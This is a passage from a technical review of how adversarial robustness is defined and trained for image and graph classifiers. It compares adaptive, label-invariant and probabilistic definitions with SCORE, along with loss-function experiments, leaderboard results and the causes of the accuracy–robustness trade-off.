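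Instead of tolerating some failures in a fixed ball, other researchers fit the ball to the data. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, begin by asking which fixed radius is safe. Their margin rate Φ(r) is the Bayes classifier's prediction-change risk at radius r. (Where there are no data, they use the Bayes label of the nearest region that has some.) It limits the conflict between accuracy and robustness:

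Bayes error ≤ lowest corrupted-instance risk ≤ Bayes error + Φ(r)

The right side is the earlier bound, error rate plus prediction-change risk, applied to the Bayes classifier. The most robust classifier's ordinary error can't exceed its corrupted-instance risk, so that error is also within Φ(r) of the Bayes error. The two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction Φ(r) of the data if labels are certain, but with uncertain labels they can disagree on half of the data and still have similar error rates.

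The guarantee can be very loose. In the earlier example of two unequal Gaussian classes with an attack radius of 0.5, Φ(r) is about 15.5%, but the most robust classifier loses only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Chowdhury and Urner construct separated classes with deterministic labels for which any radius above the safe value makes the Bayes classifier and a robust one disagree on half of the probability mass. Two equally likely points with different labels, a distance of 1 apart, show how this can happen. With a radius of 0.49, a boundary at the midpoint gives perfect accuracy and robustness. With a radius of 0.51, the balls overlap and every classifier fails at at least one point. A constant classifier fails at only one, so it minimizes the robust loss, although it mislabels half of the data. A classifier with its boundary slightly closer to one of the points has the same robust loss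 and labels both correctly, but a learner that minimizes robust loss could return either classifier.

Even a safe fixed radius can be too small for much of the data. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points in a plane. On the left, two points with different labels are 0.2 apart, so the radius can't exceed 0.1. On the right, two differently labelled points are 1.1 apart, and a good boundary could stay 0.55 from both. With a radius of 0.1 everywhere, a boundary only 0.1 from a point on the right scores just as well.

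Their adaptive robust loss lets the radius vary with x. It counts an error at (x, y) if h(x) ≠ y, or if h changes its prediction anywhere in the largest ball around x where the Bayes classifier's prediction is constant. By construction, the Bayes classifier's adaptive loss equals its ordinary error, which no classifier can beat. In the earlier two-point example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the Bayes classifier has an adaptive loss of 0.25, compared with a corrupted-instance risk of 1. A classifier that always predicts class 1 has 0.35 under both definitions.

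Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real data, Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius as c times the distance from x to the nearest training example with a different label. For c up to 1/2, balls with different labels can't overlap. They also suggest training on points sampled from these balls, and prove that a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest sampled point still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, if the input determines the label. The number of examples their guarantee requires grows faster than exponentially with the number of values in each input.

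For photographs, this estimate has the same weakness as Yang and colleagues' distances. No two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are closer than 0.212, so with c = 1/2 every ball would have a radius of at least 0.106, or 27/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found images that no longer fitted their labels at less than a third of that radius. Photographs are sparse among all possible pixel patterns, so the nearest one with a different label is far away even though images in between can lose the original label. A smaller c would shrink the balls, but we can't determine from the training set alone how small it should be.

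### Extending the Bayes classifier beyond the data

A ball has the same radius in every direction, so it must stop at the nearest label boundary even where the other directions are safe. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace it with a region that stretches as far as the data allow. Their neighbourhood-preserving classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever there are data. Anywhere else, it gives the label of the nearest region with data. For an input x, the allowed perturbations are:

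V(x) = all x' that are closer to x than to any point whose Bayes label differs or is tied

In the four-point example, moving the lower left point 0.5 to the left takes it well outside its adaptive ball of radius 0.1. The new position is closer to the original point (0.50) than to the point with the other label (0.54), so it is inside V(x), and a classifier must still give it the original label.

The neighbourhood-preserving classifier never changes its prediction within V(x), because every x' there is closer to x's class than to the other. Its robust accuracy therefore equals the Bayes accuracy, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no classifier with the same accuracy can keep its prediction constant over strictly larger regions around every input, though one may do so around some inputs if its regions around others are smaller.

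Some simple methods learn this classifier when given enough data. Nearest-neighbour voting does so if the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the training set's size, while their share of the training set shrinks to zero. With fewer neighbours, it can reach the Bayes accuracy and still make isolated errors that an attacker can find. Certain kernel methods also learn the classifier, but some histogram methods don't.

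The classifier is robust if true labels are defined by the rule it uses, which gives an unnatural input the class of the nearest natural one. But people don't classify pictures by finding the nearest natural image in pixel distance. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, the altered digits were close to the original in L∞ distance but looked like something else.

### Over-robustness on graphs

The problem is harder to see in graphs because people can't tell what a graph shows by looking at it. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studies neural networks that classify a node from its own features and its links to other nodes. The attacker may add or remove a fixed number of links. Many nodes have only a few links, so removing a small number can cut a node off from all its original neighbours.

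They use artificial graphs in which nodes of the same class link with one probability and nodes of different classes with another. Because they know these probabilities, they can compute the Bayes classifier g and tell when a change to the links makes another class more likely. They then sort perturbations of an input that the model f classifies correctly:

- The perturbed input is an adversarial example if g's label stays the same and f's changes.
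- It is an over-robust example if g's label changes and f's stays the same.

Gosch and colleagues' adversarial examples are the same as those in Suggala and colleagues' hybrid definition, and their over-robust examples cover the case that definition leaves out. A constant classifier has zero hybrid risk, but it has an over-robust example wherever the attacker can change the true label of an input it classifies correctly. With two classes, an input counts towards error-region risk exactly when f misclassifies it or its perturbation set contains an adversarial or over-robust example. Gosch and colleagues prove that the Bayes classifier has neither kind, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict under their definition.

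For most nodes in Gosch and colleagues' artificial graphs, a large share of the perturbations allowed by the usual attack budgets changed the true label. All the graph networks they tested kept their original predictions even after the true label had changed, so a considerable part of the networks' measured robustness was over-robustness. Letting the networks also use the known labels of training nodes reduced over-robustness without harming accuracy or ordinary robustness. The exact counts depend on knowing how the graphs were generated, so on real graphs Gosch and colleagues could report only similar patterns.

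### Safe and unsafe directions

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) includes label invariance in the definition of an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation δ is adversarial for h at x only if x + δ is a valid input with the same true label as x and h misclassifies it. The true labelling therefore has no adversarial perturbations. The definition excludes perturbations that change the true label, so a model that keeps the original label under such a perturbation is not counted as having an adversarial error.

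To apply this, they replace the norm with a measure of threat. A direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. If g(x, u) is the distance to the first change along u, the threat is:

threat(x, δ) = largest value over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the input in direction u. If δ changes the true label, then the direction of δ is unsafe and the label first changes at or before the end of δ, so the threat is at least 1. Limiting the threat to any value below 1 therefore excludes every perturbation that changes the label, while still allowing large perturbations in safe directions.

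Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation each have an L∞ size of 240/255 but leave the fruit recognisable. A fourth perturbation of the same size turns the picture into another class, so an L∞ ball can't separate it from the other three. The threat measure ranks them sensibly, but in practice it uses the directions from x to training images with other labels. The guarantee about values below 1 then fails, because a label can change in a direction where the training set has no example.

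### What each definition needs and what it ignores

All of these definitions still count errors and need some substitute for the true label at x'. SCORE needs the whole label distribution at x'.

| Definition | What supplies the truth at x' | Perturbations it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive robust loss | The Bayes classifier, or distances to differently labelled examples | Everything beyond the nearest label change, in all directions |
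| Neighbourhood-preserving regions | The label of the nearest region with data | Points at least as close to another class as to x |
| Adversarial and over-robust examples | A reference classifier | None within the attack budget, if the model is right at x |
| Label invariance | The true labelling, or directions to differently labelled examples | Those that change the true label |
| SCORE | The true label probabilities | None within the ball |

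The differences matter most for a model that is too smooth. If a perturbation inside the ball turns a horse into a deer and the model still predicts "horse", SCORE and the over-robustness definition penalise it. The adaptive loss and label invariance exclude that point, so they no longer penalise the correct prediction, "deer", but they don't penalise "horse" either.

Only SCORE accounts for changes in probabilities that don't change the hard label. In the example with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a constant prediction of 0.75 does as well as the true labelling on every error count in the table, but its SCORE is 0.072 instead of zero. About 440 of Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images may be of this type, since they show no clear object and don't clearly belong to a new class. Computing a model's SCORE on them would require many human judgments per perturbed image, and new judgments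 whenever the attack produced different images.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, dropping the invalid images from the benchmark. On the remaining 9,273 images, their model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human average rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The labels come from people, so the remedy doesn't rely on pixel distances. But the list of images to drop comes from attacks on one model, and attacks on another model could make different images invalid.

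## What training experiments show about divergences and the trade-off

SCORE needs the true label probabilities at perturbed images, so Pang and colleagues could not train on it directly. Researchers have instead changed the divergence in the usual objectives, the training data or the size of the network, and measured clean and robust accuracy. Changing the divergence has typically raised one of the two accuracies by one or two percentage points. More data and larger networks have raised both by more. Part of the remaining trade-off has causes that no change in the definition of robustness would remove.

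### Squared error in place of KL divergence

Pang and colleagues first compared eight losses on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues, tried three learning rates for each loss, and attacked the trained networks with 10-step PGD. The table shows seven of the losses, each at the learning rate that gave the highest robust accuracy.

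| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 distance | 70.02% | 47.76% |
| ℓ1 distance squared | 81.49% | 52.00% |
| ℓ2 distance | 77.98% | 52.74% |
| ℓ2 distance squared (squared error) | 80.59% | 54.63% |
| Square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence | 68.50% | 46.49% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 81.27% | 51.85% |
| KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.02% |

Each plain distance did worse than its square. Pang and colleagues blame the slow growth of plain distances, which shows in the gradients. With two classes, let q be the probability that the network gives the correct label, and consider how fast each loss falls as the network's raw score for that label rises:

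| q | Cross-entropy | Squared error | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy and squared error both have a gradient nine times larger at q = 0.1 than at q = 0.9. The ℓ1 distance has equal gradients at both, so much of its training signal comes from examples the network has already learned. Squared error differs from cross-entropy mainly on examples the network gets badly wrong, where the squared-error gradient is close to zero. This could help if some of those examples' labels no longer fit the perturbed images, though Pang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

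The comparison with KL divergence depends on the learning rate. At 0.1, squared error gave higher robust accuracy than KL divergence (54.63% against 53.02%) but lower clean accuracy (80.59% against 82.74%). At 0.05, it was ahead on both, with 83.38% and 54.01% against 83.21% and 51.52%. Pang and colleagues then used 0.05 for squared error and 0.1 for KL divergence, and tested the networks with the stronger AutoAttack. These are averages over five runs:

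| Objective | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

Squared error improved robust accuracy by one point under the first objective and clean accuracy by two points under TRADES. The other two differences were small. The 0.30-point gain in robust accuracy under TRADES was less than the squared-error runs' standard deviation of 0.35. Capping the loss of each example raised clean accuracy by up to 0.7 points and robust accuracy by up to 0.2.

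The best-known result comes from a larger network, WRN-28-10, trained with TRADES and one million synthetic images from a diffusion model. An earlier method by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) had reached 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues replaced KL divergence with squared error, lowered β, the weight on robustness, to 3, and reached 88.61% and 61.04%. On CIFAR-100, the same changes raised clean accuracy from 59.18% to 63.66% and robust accuracy from 30.81% to 31.08%.

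Their own test of β shows that the loss does not deserve all the credit. All of these CIFAR-10 runs used squared error:

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

At β = 6, the common setting for TRADES, training with squared error gives clean accuracy only 0.67 points higher than the earlier recipe. Lowering β to 3 adds the other two points. The comparison doesn't include a KL run at β = 3, so we can't tell whether KL divergence would have gained as much. Pang and colleagues also trained for 400 epochs with batches of 512 images, while the earlier recipe used 800 epochs and batches of 1,024. They expect longer training would have improved their results further.

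These experiments show that squared error can be a better surrogate loss than KL divergence, but they don't test SCORE as a definition. The training target is still the original image's label or the network's own prediction for the original image, and AutoAttack accuracy is still measured against the original label. Squared error could have done equally well even if the true label probabilities never varied within a ball, in which case the two definitions would be the same.

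### Later losses

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) kept KL divergence but changed its parts, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. Let a and b be the network's raw class scores at x and x', and let P and Q be the corresponding probabilities. The gradients of KL(P||Q) are:

with respect to b_i: Q_i − P_i

with respect to a_i: P_i · [(a_i − b_i) − Σ_j P_j(a_j − b_j)]

The first is the gradient of cross-entropy with P as a fixed target. The second is the gradient of a weighted squared error on the gaps between scores, if we treat b and the weights P_i·P_j as constants:

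¼ Σ_{i,j} P_i·P_j · [(a_i − a_j) − (b_i − b_j)]²

KL training therefore already contains a squared error, but the weights on that error shrink as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the weight P_i·P_j is 0.24 when P = (0.6, 0.4) and about 0.01 when P = (0.99, 0.01). Cui and colleagues let the squared error adjust the scores at x' as well, and take the weights from class averages instead of single images. A later version, generalised KL, also smooths the weights. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), their WRN-28-10 ranked ninth on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and fourth for CIFAR-100. Like the second term of TRADES, this loss compares the network's output at x' with its output at x, so its success is weak evidence about which true label to use.

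Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, object to requiring that outputs stay constant. They measured how far PGD moved the raw scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that training had already made the network too insensitive around the vulnerable images, and that the problem was where it had placed the decision boundary. The difference could also arise because their successful attacks include images that the network misclassified from the start, and because an image close to the boundary needs only a small change in score.

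Their "Robust Perception" objective lets the output change, but only at a steady rate along the line from x to x':

‖z(x + α(x' − x)) − z(x)‖ = α · ‖z(x') − z(x)‖ for every α between 0 and 1

Here z is the vector of raw scores. In training, they add a penalty to the usual loss. At their default setting, α = 0.5, the penalty is zero when the scores at the midpoint are the average of the scores at the two ends. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the effect depended on the method they added it to:

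| Method | Clean accuracy, before → after | AutoAttack accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
| TRADES | 79.67% → 80.02% | 47.62% → 47.47% |
| MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images | 77.93% → 75.44% | 46.70% → 47.03% |
| Consistency-AT, which matches predictions across altered copies | 83.42% → 84.12% | 47.72% → 48.98% |

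The gains were more consistent on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where both accuracies rose for all four methods. Wang and Liu also tried squared error, KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and cosine similarity in the penalty, and found little difference between them. The choice may matter less here than it did for Pang and colleagues because the penalty only compares outputs of the same network, while the main loss still trains the network on the labels.

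Robust Perception resembles the local equivariance behind SCORE, since both allow predictions to vary within the ball. But SCORE requires the predictions to follow the true probabilities, while Robust Perception allows any steady change, including none. Its main loss also still uses the original label as the target at x'.

A distillation method comes closer to changing the reference label. In distillation, a small student network learns from the outputs of a larger teacher network. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) uses two teachers. An ordinarily trained teacher supplies label probabilities for clean images, and an adversarially trained one supplies them for attacked images. The target at x' is therefore an estimate made at x', as SCORE would require, although it comes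 from a network that an attack can also fool. Compared with a single-teacher version, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.25% to 84.08%, and AutoAttack accuracy was nearly unchanged (51.81% to 51.69%). Because the labels for clean images changed too, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the new target at x'.

When differences are this small, the ranking of methods can depend on the summary score. Wang and Liu report both the plain average of clean and robust accuracy and their harmonic mean, which penalises a large gap between the two. In their comparison on PreActResNet-18, an earlier method has the highest plain average (66.94, against 66.82 for theirs), but theirs has the higher harmonic mean (63.07 against 62.56). *Robust Alignment* (2026) also ranks methods by the plain average. Neither score shows how much clean accuracy a point of robustness is worth to a user.

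### Data, network size and the current leaderboard

Generated data have made a larger difference than the change of loss. These WRN-70-16 networks were all tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One million generated images, KL divergence | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| One million generated images, squared error, β = 4 | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| 100 million generated images (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
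| Images from a better diffusion model (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Squared error gave about the same clean accuracy as training on a hundred times more images, but almost none of the extra robustness. The gain in the last row comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which shares three authors with SCORE. The rows also differ in training length, so they don't isolate the effect of data.

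Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. An early version, from late 2020, lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and its top entry at 91.10% and 65.87%. The current top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% and 73.71%. That is about 6.5 points more clean accuracy and about 30 points more robust accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues, so a gain in one does not always require a loss in the other.

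Bunzel reported in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy alone, so the CIFAR-10 model that RobustBench places second because of an adapted attack comes first, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy. The best AutoAttack results that Bunzel lists for the other benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
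|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ distance 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ distance 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The difference in accuracy between robust and ordinary models varies widely across these benchmarks. In the first row, the robust model is 0.17 points more accurate than an ordinary model of a related architecture. On CIFAR-100, the robust model is about 21 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

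Methods published in 2025 and 2026 have not beaten the CIFAR-10 leader in these comparisons, partly because researchers test them on smaller networks. Wang and Liu's best CIFAR-10 result, from a WRN-34-10, is 87.57% clean accuracy and 55.79% AutoAttack accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy among the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, at about 95.2%.

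### Causes that no definition removes

With unlimited data and a flexible network, whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on the reference label and on how labels vary within the balls. In real training, limited data and a limited network can each create a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, even when the true label probabilities are constant in every ball and the choice of reference label makes no difference.

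Schmidt and colleagues showed that training a robust classifier can take more examples than training an accurate one. Suppose an input has 10,000 features. Each has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the label, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner doesn't know which features go up with the label and which go down, so it flips the signs of the training examples with a negative label, averages all the examples, and uses the result as weights. The attacker can shift every feature by 0.3, which is far too little to change the true label.

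| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 19% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | about 74% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 99.6% |

Weights learned from one training example are mostly noise. The noise cancels out on an ordinary input, but an attacker can exploit every noisy weight at once. Schmidt and colleagues prove for a similar model that one example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but that to be robust, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

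A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy here, but clean accuracy is unaffected. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how adversarial training can lower clean accuracy too. They illustrate this by fitting a cubic spline, a smooth curve, to a few points on a staircase. Ordinary training produces a nearly straight line that follows the overall slope with small error. Adding perturbed points to the training data forces the curve to be flat around each example. The flat pieces are correct, but to join them smoothly the spline bends away from the staircase where data are rare, which raises its average error.

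An example with three-number inputs illustrates their argument. The true output is the weighted sum of the three numbers, with weights (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest squared length, (0, 0, 1). If the training set also includes (1, 1, 0) as a perturbed version of the example, with its correct label of 1, the weights with the smallest squared length that fit both are (½, ½, 1).

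The extra example halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second. If the second input varies much more than the first, the expected squared error rises. For independent inputs with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10 for the first two, it rises from 1 to 11 × ¼ = 2.75. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this increase can't occur if all inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, or if the examples determine every weight. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the training set grew, which fits this explanation.

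Their remedy is robust self-training. It uses unlabelled inputs in two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and let it label the unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a robust model that fits the original examples and their perturbations, but otherwise stays close to the ordinary model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs.

In the three-number example, the second step gives the weights (10/11, 1/11, 1) and lowers the expected error to about 0.09, less than with either earlier method. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. This is because the true weights satisfy all the constraints, so moving the ordinary solution to the nearest point that satisfies them can't take it further from the true weights. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training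 at every training set size they tried. This is further evidence that some of the observed trade-off comes from finite data.

The other cause is a model that is too simple. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives tasks where simple classifiers can be accurate but only more complex ones can also be robust. This can happen with just three equally likely points in a plane, two positive ones at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a negative one at (0, −0.5), when the attacker can move a point by a distance of 1. A straight boundary just below the positive points classifies all three correctly, but it is so close to them that every attack succeeds. A vertical boundary at 1.5 misclassifies one positive point but resists every attack on the other two. The best straight boundaries have either 100% clean and 0% robust accuracy, or 67% of each. A curved boundary can have 100%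 of both, because points with different labels are more than 3 apart, which is over twice the distance the attacker can move them.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the results for deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels. But fitting one label per image is easier than keeping that label constant throughout a ball around the image, and network size does matter in practice. When Takahashi and colleagues enlarged the student network in the single-teacher method from 1 million to 21 million parameters, clean accuracy rose from 78.87% to 83.93% and AutoAttack accuracy from 44.29% to 53.52%. A larger network may also be easier to train, so these figures don't prove that the small one couldn't represent a better classifier.

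### Tolerating a small share of bad perturbations

Another response to the trade-off is to give up on the worst case. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier is right after a random perturbation:

probabilistic robustness at x = Pr over random x' near x [ h(x') = y ]

A user can accept an input as safe if this probability is, say, at least 99%, which allows up to 1% of perturbations to be bad. The relaxed definition that Zhang and Sun studied works this way. Robey and colleagues (2022) and others have trained networks for such goals by focusing on the worst few per cent of random perturbations instead of the single worst one.

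Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, bound this quantity with a KL divergence. Unlike every KL divergence discussed so far, theirs compares two distributions over perturbed inputs, not over labels. The first, p_dis, says where random perturbations of x fall, and is a Gaussian centred on x. The second, p_vic, puts more probability on inputs where the network does badly:

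p_vic(x') = exp(c · f(x')) / Z

Here f(x') is the cross-entropy at x' with the original label, c is a positive constant, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the two distributions hardly overlap, random perturbations rarely land where the network fails. The bound is:

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − [ln Z − H(p_dis) − KL(p_dis||p_vic)] / γ

H(p_dis) is the entropy of the Gaussian, and γ is the lowest value of c · f over all misclassified points. A larger divergence improves the bound if Z stays the same, whereas a smaller divergence is better in SCORE.

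The formula is simpler than it looks. Writing out the divergence gives KL(p_dis||p_vic) = ln Z − H(p_dis) − c · (average of f under p_dis), so the expression in square brackets is just c times the average cross-entropy under random noise. As in the earlier bound on worst-case error, a misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so γ is at least c · ln 2. Therefore:

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average cross-entropy under noise) / ln 2

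This is Markov's inequality. A divergence does control a misclassification count here, but the guarantee comes from the ordinary training loss.

Maximising the bound with γ fixed therefore also means training on Gaussian noise. In practice, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir instead search for harmful perturbations with noisy gradient steps, then give slightly less weight to images with a very high loss. With their example value of 0.001 for the constant that sets these weights, two images whose losses differ by 10 get weights that differ by only 1%. Their method therefore stays close to ordinary adversarial training, with a different way of choosing x'.

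With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared it with PGD training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness, noise scale 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness, noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

(Probabilistic robustness exceeds clean accuracy in the last two rows, so they apparently measured it only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise.)

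At the larger noise scale, the new method gained 3.6 points of probabilistic robustness over PGD training and lost 13.3 points of accuracy under attack. PGD training had lowered clean accuracy by nearly 12 points, and the new method recovered less than half a point of that. Accepting a few bad perturbations did not make this network nearly as accurate as an ordinary one, although a network that accurate could still satisfy the relaxed definition.
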